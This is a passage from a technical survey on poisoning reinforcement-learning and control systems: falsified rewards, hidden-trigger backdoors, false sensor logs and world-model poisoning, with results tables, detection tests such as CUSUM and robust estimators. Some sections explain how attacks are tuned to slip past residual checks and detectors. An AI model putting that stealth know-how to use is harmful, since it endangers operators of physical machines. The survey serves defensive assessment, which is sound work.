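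The attacker chooses the false rewards without access to the victim's network, by training a separate learner on the same data and estimating how each reward affects that learner's Q-values. *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, an earlier manuscript by the same researchers, compared this attack with a uniform one that divided the same budget into equal reward increases. Each experiment consisted of five training runs with different random seeds.

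| Task | Actions | Rewards changed | Return before the drop | Lowest return under attack | Under the uniform attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Discrete | All, by 0.1 on average | 0.65 | 0.3 | Above 0.45 |
| Hopper | Continuous | 2%, by 4 on average | 3,000 | 2,600 | Almost no drop |
| Walker2d | Continuous | 2%, by 4 on average | 3,800 | 2,500 | Fluctuates between 3,200 and 4,000, as without an attack |

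The drop was larger on the discrete task, but the attacker could change every record on that task. A change of 4 is also large for Hopper, whose rewards range from 0 to 6. An attacker with access to the victim's network could reduce Hopper's return to 2,000.

The learner eventually recovers because the online data is clean. But even a temporary drop in performance can be dangerous for a physical machine, since it happens in operation, after the policy has passed its acceptance test.

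### Hidden triggers

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. Early work used Atari games, which have only a few possible actions. *TrojDRL* (2019) added a small patch to the corner of the screen in 20,000 of 80 million training states and changed the rewards so that the target action looked best whenever the patch was visible. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, the poisoned policy with the patch on the screen lost a life after 24 states on average, compared with 723 for a clean policy.

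In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) changed the colour values of pixels by at most 8 out of 255 in 5% of the training images, without altering rewards or actions. When a faint watermark later appeared in Breakout, the policy took the attacker's chosen action at least 97% of the time. In Seaquest, a harder game with 18 actions, the attacks were easier to notice, because making the policy misbehave in one chosen state usually cut its average score by about half even in normal play. The attacker also needed the victim's network weights, since changes computed on a different network failed even when applied to all the training data.

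Many early attacks also relied on very large false rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that these attacks fail if the learner rejects rewards outside the task's normal range. Their attack stays within that range. It finds actions in the training data that led to high returns, adds the trigger to the matching observations and records the target action in place of the real one. The attack reached a 100% success rate on several tasks.

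*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) plants triggers in stored datasets for continuous control. The attacker first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible and uses it to find a bad action for each state. The attacker then adds the trigger to 10% of the records, replaces their actions with bad ones and gives them high rewards. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies lost 3.4% of their reward on average. With the trigger present for 20 steps, or 5% of an episode, they lost 54% to 65% on three simulated robots and 47% in a driving task. The losses were larger when the 20 steps were consecutive than when they were separate.

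Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, because clean records never contain the trigger and so can't correct what the policy does when the trigger appears. The effect of false rewards like those of Yu and colleagues fades because the robot soon tries the overvalued actions.

Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested the same attacks on tasks with discrete and continuous actions. On four Atari games, TrojDRL made the policy take the target action 88% to 99% of the time, and SleeperNets, which poisons rewards in stored experience, did so 100% of the time. The versions adapted to continuous actions did much worse on three robots simulated in MuJoCo, even though the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps instead of 0.3%. The adapted TrojDRL attack also cut HalfCheetah's reward without the trigger from 1,736 to 604. SleeperNets did better in simulated tasks where the robot relies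 on a depth camera. In one of them, a road crossing, it reached 99.8% but cut the reward without the trigger by a third.

The number of motors may partly explain the poor results on the MuJoCo robots. The attacks' target action was −1 for every motor, with a tolerance of 0.2. A uniformly random action hits this target once in a hundred tries on Reacher, a simulated arm with two motors, once in a thousand on Hopper, which has three, and once in a million on HalfCheetah, which has six. TrojDRL's success rates fall in the same order, at 66%, 26% and 20%. However, SleeperNets failed completely on Reacher, so the odds of hitting the target by chance can't be the whole explanation. The tampered simulator, which replaces commands instead of rewards, worked on both kinds of task, so continuous actions don't generally protect against triggers.

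Nearly all of these continuous tests use extreme targets. Ma, Zhou and colleagues used maximum torque on Pendulum and maximum speed on a two-legged walker. *Fox in the Henhouse* used no movement, the lowest setting in its pushing game. As the throttle example showed, extreme commands can be easier to induce than moderate ones, so these tests provide little evidence about moderate targets such as braking slightly too late.

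The triggers are becoming more realistic. In the pushing game, the trigger is an opponent that stands still for four steps, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with any sensor once the policy is in use. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses an image generator to design triggers that an attacker can print and place in a robot's surroundings. The attack poisons only the training states where the choice of action matters most. On a real wheeled robot, it was more effective than earlier backdoors.

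### What to require of a test

An assessor who commissions or reads such a test should first check that it includes random noise at the same attack cost, because noise alone can do considerable damage. Xu and colleagues prove that their random-time attack can't change which policy is best when every episode has the same length, as in HalfCheetah, where episodes last 1,000 steps. Yet with 1% of the rewards falsified, the attack cut the reward of DDPG's best policy from 9,341 to 6,622 and that of TD3's from 9,610 to 7,694. An attack that reduces DDPG's reward on HalfCheetah by a quarter therefore does no more damage than noise.

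For a stored dataset, the tester can take the attack's changes to the rewards and assign them to records at random. This keeps the number of changed records, the size of each change and the total change the same. Matching only one of these can mislead. For example, two attacks that each change 1% of the records aren't comparable if one makes changes ten times as large.

Testing with a weak attack can also make a vulnerable learner look safe. Other researchers had tested a robust learner by reversing the sign of its rewards. When Xu and colleagues reversed the sign of 1% of the rewards on Hopper, TD3 still scored 3,157. Their evasion attack falsified the same number of steps and reduced its score to 159.

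The test should cover several learning algorithms and several complete training runs of each. At 1% on Hopper, evasion left SAC with a reward of 2,220 and TD3 with 159, so a test on SAC alone would have understated the danger. In the simulated version of Rathbun and colleagues' task, in which a robot has to carry a ball to a table without dropping it, SleeperNets had an average success rate of 74.5% with a standard deviation of 49.4 points. A spread that wide means the attack almost always worked after some training runs and almost never after others. The assessor should therefore ask for the result of each run as well as the average, and should not accept repeated trials of a single trained policy in place of further training runs.

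The tester should define the attacker's target before the test starts. For continuous actions, the definition includes the radius around the target action, the distance measure and the states in which the tester checks the policy. For a trigger, it includes the cue and how long it lasts. The report should also state how often a clean policy meets the target, since a target that resembles normal behaviour is easy to reach. If the attacker wants a moderate action, success with an extreme one does not show that the attack works.

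Finally, the tester should count unsafe states as well as lost reward. *TrojDRL* measured something similar, the time until the player lost a life, but most later studies report only rewards or how often the policy took the target action. Suppose the warehouse vehicle earns 100 points per trip, and poisoning makes it hit the loading bay and score nothing on one trip in 50. Its average reward falls by 2%. SAC's reward varied by about 3% between training runs even when the attacks on Hopper had almost no effect, so a 2% loss would go unnoticed.

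Counting collisions would reveal the problem only if the tester ran enough trips. Fifty test trips have a 36% chance of including no collision, and the tester needs 149 to bring that chance below 5%. If the vehicle brakes late only when a trigger is present, those trips must include the trigger.

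## Checking recorded dynamics and world models for poisoning

Most attacks tested on deep reinforcement learners falsify rewards. Falsifying states or next states corrupts the learner's model of how the machine moves, and so the plans it makes with that model.

### From impossible transitions to unlikely ones

Rakhsha and colleagues compared false rewards with false transitions in the tabular case. On the strip of ten cells with three actions, there are 59,048 policies besides the target, but they proved that the attacker only has to make the target policy's average reward higher than those of the 20 that differ from it in one cell. False rewards don't change how often each policy visits each state, so the conditions are linear and always have a solution. Those frequencies do change with false transitions, which makes the problem much harder, and sometimes no solution exists.

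In the two-state task from the discussion of reward shaping, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0 in either state. Always staying therefore earns 1 per step whichever state follows, so false transitions cannot make moving the better choice.

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, studied an attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities. This attacker knows only which next states can follow each state and action. With probability δ, the attacker replaces the true next state with one drawn at random from that list, so the learner sees

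false probability = (1 − δ) · true probability + δ / number of possible next states

The attacker can also falsify rewards. Suppose that an attempt to move right on the strip succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the vehicle in place. With δ = 1, the recorded success rate falls to 50%. The attacker can't lower it further or make the vehicle appear to move left. If the motion is deterministic, the list has one entry and the attacker can't change the transition at all.

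With a table, a defender can enforce this limit by rejecting any transition that has probability zero. On a machine with Gaussian disturbances, that check rejects nothing, because every next state has a positive probability density. In the vehicle's sample record, a force of −1 changes the velocity from 1 to 0.85. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.01, a false velocity of 0 is 85 standard deviations from the expected value. The check still accepts it, because its density is positive, at about 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁹ of the peak.

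Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, makes the same point about fitted models. If the disturbance can take any value, the true model is consistent with every poisoned dataset, because some disturbance could explain any false reading. A defender therefore has to assess how likely the required disturbances are, or how large the residuals are compared with the usual noise.

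The tabular measure of attack size also needs replacing. Rakhsha and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states, which gives at most 2 per state-action pair. On a deterministic machine, a false position scores 2 whether it is off by a micrometre or a kilometre. With Gaussian disturbances, a shift of one standard deviation scores 0.77 and a shift of four scores 1.91, so the measure barely distinguishes a shift of four standard deviations from a shift of forty. Residuals measured in standard deviations keep growing with the size of the shift.

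A defender also has to examine records together. A shift of half a standard deviation is unremarkable in one record, but if 100 records share it, their average residual is five standard errors from zero.

### What a false record does to a fitted model

Engineers often fit linear models by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals. For a machine that follows x′ = ax without control, the estimate of a is the sum of x · x′ divided by the sum of x². Suppose the true value is 0.7 and the log holds three noise-free records, with states 1, 2 and 3. An attacker wants the estimate to be 1, so that the machine never seems to settle.

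| Attack | Recorded next states | Estimate of a | Euclidean size of change | Residuals under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add 1.4 to the first | 2.1, 1.4, 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3, −0.2, −0.3 |
| Add 1.4 to the third | 0.7, 1.4, 3.5 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.3, −0.6, 0.5 |
| Add 0.3x to each | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1.12 | 0, 0, 0 |

Changing the third record has three times the effect of making the same change to the first, because each record's weight is proportional to its state. The last attack needs the smallest change and leaves no residuals, so only a comparison with an earlier or independent model would expose it.

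An attacker on a sensor can't alter one record alone, because each reading is the next state of one record and the state of the following one. Russo derives the result for a linear system. If the attacker adds Δx to the readings and Δu to the recorded commands, the disturbance appears, under the true model, to be

w̃ₜ = wₜ + Δx₍t+1₎ − A·Δxₜ − B·Δuₜ

One false reading thus enters two successive disturbances, and a defender can look for the resulting correlation between neighbouring residuals.

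Even random sensor errors bias the fit. One of Russo's examples is x′ = 0.7x + 0.5u + w, with random commands and disturbances of variance 1. If an attacker adds independent errors of variance 1 to every reading, the estimate of the first coefficient approaches 0.50 as the log grows, so the machine seems to settle faster than it does. A defender who knows the usual noise level would notice the attack, because the variance of the residuals rises from 1 to about 2.35.

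Russo also poisoned the commands in this example by replacing them with unrelated random ones from the same distribution. This shrinks the estimated effect of the commands towards zero, so a designer would conclude that the motor does nothing. No test of the commands alone can detect the replacement, but a test of whether the commands help to predict the motion can. With 1,000 records, the statistic for this second test was 233 for the clean data and 0.15 for the poisoned data.

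### How one-step errors build up

A planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If the model's coefficient is 1 instead of the true 0.7, its prediction from state 1 is off by 0.3 after one step, 0.66 after three and 0.97 after ten.

Suppose instead that the model has the right coefficient but every prediction adds the same error e. After H steps, the total error is

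e · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1))

| Machine without control | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles, a = 0.7 | e | 2.2e | 3.2e |
| Drifts, a = 1 | e | 3e | 10e |
| Diverges, a = 1.2 | e | 3.6e | 26e |

Early errors fade on a machine that settles by itself, so the total error never exceeds 3.3e. But if the machine diverges, an attacker can do a lot of damage with one-step errors too small to stand out.

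Many planners limit prediction errors by looking only a few steps ahead, carrying out the first action, and then planning again from a new measurement. The errors then don't accumulate from one plan to the next, but every plan still relies on the same wrong model.

### Falsified sensor data and a chosen gain

King and colleagues used false dynamics to install a gain chosen by the attacker. They consider falsified sensor data in continuous time more realistic than the false discrete-time costs used in earlier work, because learning controllers depend on large streams of sensor data that often travel to a separate control centre. This argument is sound for the many controllers that compute their own costs, though they offer no incident data to support it. Huang and Zhu also listed state measurements as a target for future work.

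The learner fits a model to sampled data, converts it to continuous time and computes the best gain for cost weights it already knows. The attacker knows this procedure and proceeds in two steps:

1. Find the matrix A closest to the true estimate for which the target gain would be optimal.
2. Simulate this false machine under the recorded commands and replace the recorded states with the simulated ones.

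With one state, and with B and both cost weights equal to 1, the data must show a machine whose state changes at the rate

a = (1 − K²) / (2K)

If the true rate is 0, a learner trained on clean data chooses K = −1. To make it choose K = −2, the attacker must make the machine appear to diverge at a rate of 0.75, and to make it choose K = −0.5, the attacker must make the machine appear to settle at that rate. The attacker can produce any negative gain by choosing the right false rate.

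This is no longer true with several commands. The attack leaves B and the action weights R unchanged, which forces the product RKB to be symmetric with no positive eigenvalues. The problem also contains products of two unknown matrices, so unlike the false-cost problem, it isn't convex. King and colleagues solve it approximately by adjusting one matrix at a time.

The test system was random, with four states and two commands. The poisoned learner's gains came within 0.14 of the target, whose largest entry was 9.36. But the false dynamics were far from the true ones. The change in A has a Euclidean size of 2.80, almost twice that of A itself (1.43). Most of the change is in the rate at which the fourth state grows by itself, which rises from 0.11 to 2.57. On its own, that state would double every 0.27 seconds instead of every 6.3, and an engineer who knew the machine would probably notice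 the difference.

King and colleagues aim to change the recorded states as little as possible, but their two steps minimise the change in the matrix A instead. Similar matrices can produce very different trajectories, so a smaller change to the recorded states may suffice.

Their attack also leaves the recorded costs unchanged, so they no longer match the false states. The learner doesn't detect the mismatch because it never uses the recorded costs. A designer could catch the basic attack by recomputing each cost from the recorded state and command, but King and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the costs could falsify them to match.

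### Controllers designed straight from data

Some methods design a controller from recorded data without first fitting a model of the machine. In virtual reference feedback tuning, the designer specifies how the controlled machine should respond, and the method fits the controller's parameters to recorded commands and outputs. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, attacked this method on a simulated flexible transmission with 512 records. The attacker knows the design method but not the machine, and poisons the records to make the resulting controller fit the clean data as badly as possible.

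The data were recorded using either a single pulse or random commands. The table shows how often the resulting controller was unstable in 512 simulations. The size given for each change is an upper limit, measured relative to the Euclidean norm of the clean signal.

| Change to commands | Change to outputs | Unstable with a pulse | Unstable with random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% to 5.7% | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
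| 10% | 1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75% |
| 20% | 1% | 47% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 89% |

With the pulse and command changes of up to 20%, allowing larger output changes made instability rarer. This can happen because the attacker maximised the fitting error rather than instability. Random noise on the commands, within the same 20% limit, did little harm.

The attack almost never destabilised the machine when it did not change the recorded commands, so Russo and Proutiere recommend checking those commands strictly. That check wouldn't be enough against a larger falsification such as Digge and colleagues' 2026 attack, which changes only the recorded states.

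Russo and Proutiere also give an upper limit on how far an attack can move the controller's parameters. The limit is low when the recorded signals vary enough to determine every parameter well. But the proof assumes that false outputs never make the data less informative, which isn't true in general. Suppose the controller has one parameter, equal to the ratio of command to output. Halving every recorded output doubles the parameter, but the formula allows an increase of only 50%. Russo's later paper describes this kind of attack, which makes the data less informative to increase the estimation error.

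In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) repeated the attack on a validated digital replica of a real building. Subtle changes to the data again made the controller perform significantly worse.

Small changes can be easy to detect. In the later paper, Russo first let an attacker enlarge the residuals as much as possible within a limit on the size of the changes. A test of residual variance easily detected the attack, even with small changes. A second attacker maximised the estimation error while keeping several statistics within a fixed percentage of their clean values: the sum of squared residuals, the correlations between residuals up to 25 steps apart, and the measure of how well the commands predict the motion.

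With a limit of 5% on each statistic and on the size of the changes, the average error in A was about 2 in a 500-step log, while the coefficients in the simulated system's equation are between 0.9 and 1.6 in size. The statistics showed no sign of poisoning, but an engineer with even a rough model of the machine could have noticed an error that large. Tsuboi and colleagues' 2026 attack, described earlier, goes further by leaving the anomaly score practically unchanged.

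### Changing the machine itself

An attacker can also change the training environment without altering the records. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) considers an attacker that can alter physical parameters such as friction or gravity but knows neither the dynamics nor the victim's learning algorithm. The attacker is a second reinforcement learner that watches the victim's trajectories and adjusts the parameters to bring the victim's behaviour closer to a target while changing the environment as little as possible.

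On a grid world, this attack did about as well as an earlier attack that had full knowledge of the task. It also worked against a deep reinforcement learner on a control task with continuous states, where earlier attacks of this kind didn't apply.

Every record in such a log is accurate, so a model fitted to the log leaves normal residuals. Comparing it with an older model would reveal the change, but the operator couldn't distinguish the change from wear, as with the warehouse vehicle's brakes. The operator would have to inspect the environment or the simulator's settings.

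### Poisoning a world model through its fine-tuning data

A world model is a learned predictor of the next state that an agent uses for planning. SWAAP, an attack by Hu and colleagues, poisons the data used to fine-tune such models. Its main target, TD-MPC2, compresses each state into 512 numbers, compares 512 three-step action sequences, and carries out the first action of the best one. Fine-tuning starts from a model trained on a million clean records and uses 5,000 more, in which the attacker can change only some of the next states.

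The first stage searches for a harmful model that stays close to the true dynamics:

minimise (true return when the agent plans with the false model) + λ · (false model's squared prediction error)

A larger λ makes the model more accurate but less harmful. The difficulty is that a change in the model affects the return only through the plans the agent makes with it.

The second stage picks the records that disagree most with the harmful model and alters their next states so that ordinary training moves the victim towards that model. It minimises

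(1 − α) · (1 − cosine of the angle between the two training updates) + α · (stealth penalty)

One update is what the poisoned data would cause, and the other would bring the victim closer to the harmful model. The stealth penalty is lowest when the distance between each false next state and the true one equals the victim's own prediction error. A false record that meets this condition can still have up to twice the normal residual if the false next state is shifted away from the prediction.

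The table shows the results for Humanoid-Walk, a task in which a simulated human figure learns to walk, with α = 0.9.

| Share of records poisoned | Number of records | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 866 | – |
| 1% | 50 | 844 | 3% |
| 5% | 250 | 739 | 15% |
| 10% | 500 | 521 | 40% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 317 | 63% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 242 | 72% |

Results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 332 when 10% of the records were poisoned. Hu and colleagues report only one poisoning level for DINO-WM, a world model that plans from camera images. Poisoning 15% of the records cut its success rate on a pushing task from 92% to 77%.

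The share of poisoned records doesn't determine the damage on its own. Hu and colleagues kept 500 poisoned records and enlarged the log from 5,000 records to 25,000, which reduced the poisoned share to 2%. The return was 679, a loss of 22%, which was larger than the loss from poisoning 5% of the smaller log. An assessor should therefore record the number of poisoned records as well as their share.

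In the main experiments, poisoning 10% of the records reduced the return by 4% to 25% across twelve tasks, with an average of 13% and a loss of 11% on Humanoid-Walk. Two of the tasks put more weight on stealth than the others. As a control, Hu and colleagues replaced the harmful model with a randomly altered one. This still reduced the return by 7% on average, and on two tasks it did more damage than the real attack. About half of the average loss therefore doesn't depend on finding a harmful model.

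The effect of the planning horizon fits the calculation of how errors build up. With 512 action sequences, poisoning cut the return from 855 to 594 when the agent planned three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 when it planned six. At nine steps, even the clean model's return was only 37, which left little room for poisoning to reduce it. Hu and colleagues write that the attack is slightly less effective at longer horizons, but their figures support this only at nine steps.

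### What the detectors found

Hu and colleagues compared each recorded next state with the prediction of the original clean model. On Humanoid-Walk, the average relative residual was 0.090 both before and after poisoning. This average is a weak test because 90% of the records are clean. If poisoning raised the residual of every false record by 40%, the average would rise by only 4%. On Cheetah-Run, a simulated running task, the average rose from 0.028 to 0.034.

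They also tried CUSUM, which adds up unusually large residuals along a trajectory. The table gives the chance that a poisoned trajectory scores higher than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Push is a task for a simulated robot arm.

| Task | Weight on stealth, α | Poisoned scores higher | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.1 | 67% | 20% | 10% |
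| Humanoid-Walk | 0.9 | 52% | 10% | 10% |
| Push | 0.1 | 86% | 40% | 6% |
| Push | 0.5 | 55% | 8% | 6% |
| Push | 0.9 | 51% | 8% | 6% |

CUSUM detects the attack only when the attacker puts little weight on stealth. The Humanoid-Walk figures come from ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories, so one trajectory changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

TRIM, which leaves out the records with the largest residuals during training, lowered the return on Humanoid-Walk from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the false records led TRIM to discard clean ones. If TRIM had discarded a fifth of the data, all of it clean, the poisoned share would have risen only from 10% to 12.5%, which is too little to explain the drop by itself. The discarded records may have been especially useful. A tester should also run TRIM on clean data to see how much it lowers the return without an attack.

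If the log preserves the order of the records, a simpler check would catch the standard version of the attack, because a false next state doesn't match the start of the following record. The simplest version of Digge and colleagues' attack has the same mismatch. Hu and colleagues also built a version without it. With 5% of the records poisoned, this version reduced the return to 784, a loss of about 10%. The average residual was 0.102, slightly above the 0.090 for clean data.

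Poisoning is easier to detect in the fine-tuned model than in the data. On Push, the model's relative prediction error in operation rose from 0.080 to 0.171, although the return fell by only 8%. On a task where a robot arm lifts a cube, the error more than tripled. Hu and colleagues regard monitoring this error as a late defence, since the robot may already have misbehaved. An operator could check the error earlier by testing each new model on trusted trajectories before using it, but those trajectories would have to include the situations in which the poisoned model causes the robot to misbehave.

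### How far the results carry

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, weights and training loss, and can collect clean data from a copy of the environment. The warehouse contractor with last week's models and the training code would meet most of these conditions, but an outsider wouldn't.

In a preliminary test, an attacker with less knowledge used a model of one robot task to poison the data of a victim trained on many tasks. With 10% of the records poisoned, the victim's return fell by 19% on the same task and 18% on another. Returns varied between episodes by more than either drop, and the attack used a low stealth weight of 0.1, the setting at which CUSUM detected poisoning best.

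None of the defences was adapted to the attack, and Hu and colleagues say that stronger detectors might catch it. The attack was designed only to lower the total return, so it doesn't show whether someone could poison a world model's fine-tuning data to make a vehicle brake late at one loading bay and drive normally everywhere else.

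## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

An operator who fine-tunes a vehicle's policy on a week of logs can check the records before training, use a learning method that tolerates some false records, and calculate how much damage a given number of false records could do. The checks take the least effort, so they come first.

### Checks on the records

If the cost depends only on the state and the action, the engineer can recompute it, as described earlier, and train on the recomputed values. This removes false costs but not false states.

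Russo advises combining tests that use prior knowledge of the machine with tests that don't, because that knowledge may be biased. Designers usually know most about the commands, since they often draw them at random from a known distribution. If 1,000 independent, normally distributed commands have mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of their squares should be close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An attacker who makes every command 5% larger raises the sum to about 1,100, which is suspicious, but a 2% increase raises it only to about 1,040, which is within normal variation. A designer who has kept a copy of the commands can instead compare it directly with the commands in the data.

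For the states, the engineer can compute residuals under a reference model, such as one fitted when the machine was new. A single-step test raises an alarm when one residual is too large. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test adds the residuals up. Let z be the residual in standard deviations of the usual noise. After each record, the running sum S changes to

max(0, S + z − k)

and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero when the data are clean.

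Suppose an attacker raises every recorded next velocity by half a standard deviation. With k = 0.25 and h = 20, the sum grows by 0.25 per record on average and reaches the limit after about 80 records, or 8 seconds at ten records a second. A single-step threshold of 4.5 standard deviations has the same false-alarm rate, about one in 300,000 clean records if the residuals are independent and normally distributed, but it would take about 32,000 biased records, or nearly an hour, to trigger an alarm.

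A shift smaller than k doesn't accumulate in this test, so a steady shift of 0.2 standard deviations would usually pass, even though it adds up to two standard deviations over a ten-step plan on a machine that drifts. Lowering k catches smaller shifts, but the reference model's own error limits how low k can be set, because a biased prediction produces the same residuals as a biased record.

Hu and colleagues ran a CUSUM test on SWAAP, their attack on world models. The test was calibrated on clean trajectories and added up the length of each residual, ignoring its direction. If false next states are about as far from the predictions as clean ones, the sum barely changes, even if they all err in the same direction. A separate test on each signed component of the residual might reveal a shared direction.

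### Fitting a model to partly false records

*Trimmed fitting* discards the records with the largest residuals and fits the model to the rest, but it can discard the wrong records. In the earlier three-record log of a machine that follows x′ = 0.7x, a false next state of 3.5 at state 3 raised the least-squares estimate to 1. The second record, which is genuine, then had the largest residual. Discarding that record and refitting gives 1.12, even further from the true value of 0.7.

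Ranking the records by their residuals under a trusted model with a coefficient of 0.7 and discarding those with the largest residuals would remove the false one. TRIM, the trimming method that Hu and colleagues tested, ranks records this way against a reference model and discards the worst 20%, but it keeps false records with ordinary residuals.

A designer can also keep every record and minimise the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals. An attacker then gains no extra influence over the fit by making a false value more extreme. In the three-record log, the false record at state 3 balances the genuine ones at 1 and 2, so any coefficient from 0.7 to 1.17 fits equally well. With one more genuine record at state 1, the method returns exactly 0.7, while least squares gives 0.98.

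Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, proved that this estimator can recover a linear system exactly, with high probability, after a finite number of steps. The attacker may push the system by any amount that isn't too extreme, even if every push is in the same direction. But the probability of an attack at each step must be below one half, whatever happened before, and the attacks must vary enough to move the state in every direction. The proof also assumes that the system settles by itself and that nothing disturbs it between attacks. With ordinary Gaussian noise, exact recovery is impossible, and the error shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of steps.

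Learning the true system from the log requires that the attacker sometimes pause. Suppose the true system is x′ = 0.5x, and at every step the attacker pushes the state by 1 in the direction opposite to its current sign. The state soon alternates between ⅔ and −⅔, so the log fits x′ = −x perfectly.

The theorem covers physical pushes on a real machine, which leave the log accurate. Falsified logs are harder to deal with. One false sensor reading affects two residuals, so false readings in a quarter of the log could spoil half of the residuals. An insider can also choose which records to change, such as those with large states, whereas the theorem assumes that attacks happen at random times.

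Later work covers more kinds of system. *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies linear systems whose state the designer can only partly observe. It found that minimising the sum of the residuals' Euclidean lengths gave smaller errors and faster recovery than minimising the sum of absolute values. *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves an error bound for the Euclidean-length estimator on nonlinear systems.

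### Offline learners that tolerate corruption

An offline learner can't collect new data to check a suspicious record. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that robust offline learning is generally impossible if the learner doesn't know what share of the data is corrupted. An engineer therefore has to assume a share, at least implicitly, when choosing settings such as how many records to trim.

Yang and colleagues made implicit Q-learning (IQL) more robust with three changes. They rescale the states, using the mean and spread of all states and next states. They replace the squared error in fitting Q-values with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the loss becomes linear at 1, an error of 10 influences the fit no more than an error of 1. They also train several Q-functions and use one of the lower estimates. The estimates tend to differ for corrupted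 records, so those records get lower values and have less influence on the policy.

The table gives scores from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (an expert), averaged over three simulated robots, with 30% of the records corrupted.

| Corrupted entry | IQL, random noise | Robust IQL, random noise | IQL, adversarial changes | Robust IQL, adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 34 | 39 | 34 | 52 |
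| Action | 63 | 73 | 31 | 54 |
| Reward | 59 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Next state | 19 | 58 | 9 | 54 |

Robust IQL helps most with false next states, for which Yang and colleagues chose the Huber loss. The adversarial changes are not a worst case, since Robust IQL scored higher under adversarial changes to the states (52) than under random noise (39). The attack used separately trained value functions to compute its changes to states, actions and next states, and it changed rewards only by reversing their sign. An attacker who optimised against Robust IQL itself might do more damage.

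The paper's theory for the original IQL has a similar gap. The error due to corruption grows with the square root of the average corruption per record, so it vanishes on large datasets only if that average falls to zero. The average doesn't fall to zero when an attacker can falsify a fixed share of the records, as the warehouse contractor can.

False states remained a weakness in later tests. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes how the learner updates its value network. Before each update, the method moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the error fastest. It then computes the correction there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose error stays low when they change slightly.

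With adversarial changes to the states alone or to several entries, IQL's average score rose from 22 to 36, and Robust IQL's from 38 to 40. Xu and Chen call the improvement consistent, which is true of IQL, but Robust IQL did worse in 4 of 12 comparisons. They also used different step lengths for random and adversarial corruption, and an operator wouldn't know which kind to expect. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests a method for learners that train offline and then online, with corrupted data in both stages.

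### Weighting the data by a trusted sample

Engineers often have a small set of records that they trust, for example from commissioning the machine. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) uses such a set to decide how much a policy should imitate each trajectory in a larger dataset. A classifier learns to tell trusted trajectories from the rest. If the classifier gives a trajectory probability d of being trusted, the trajectory's weight is d/(1 − d), kept between 0.001 and 2. The weight is 1 when d = 0.5 and 0.25 when d = 0.2. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, with each trajectory counting in proportion to its weight.

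The theorem bounds the policy's imitation error on clean data, apart from errors made by the classifier. The bound doesn't depend on the corrupted share of the data, α, as long as the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − α). The maximum weight of 2 used in the experiments meets this condition for corrupted shares up to 50%.

They tested four simulated robots with 20% to 100% of the trajectories corrupted, and report that the method kept over 80% of its clean performance when up to 60% were corrupted. On HalfCheetah, with noise added to the actions in every trajectory, they report a return above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary behavior cloning. This is hard to explain, because the trusted set only determines the weights, and weighting can't recover clean actions from a dataset that contains none. It is also unclear why ordinary cloning lost 40% to 50% of its return when they shuffled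 the next states, since cloning doesn't use them. An assessor should reproduce both results before relying on the method.

The corruptions were generic and covered whole trajectories or large parts of them. The contractor who wants late braking at one loading bay would change only a few seconds of each trip, so the classifier might still rate the trip as normal.

### Training against an attacker who adapts

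Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained an agent together with its attackers. The agent is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It learns a new task from a history of its own actions and rewards, without changing its weights. During training, the attackers learn to falsify some of these rewards so that the agent does badly, while the agent learns to pick the best action from the falsified history.

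The tests included attackers that adjust to the agent's past behaviour. On bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions and the state doesn't change, the agent did better under a learned attacker than algorithms designed for corrupted rewards. The method also worked on tasks with changing states. But it only addresses false rewards, and its training requires clean environments and the correct action for each example. A control engineer who had the correct actions might not need to learn a policy.

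### Voting among policies trained on separate data

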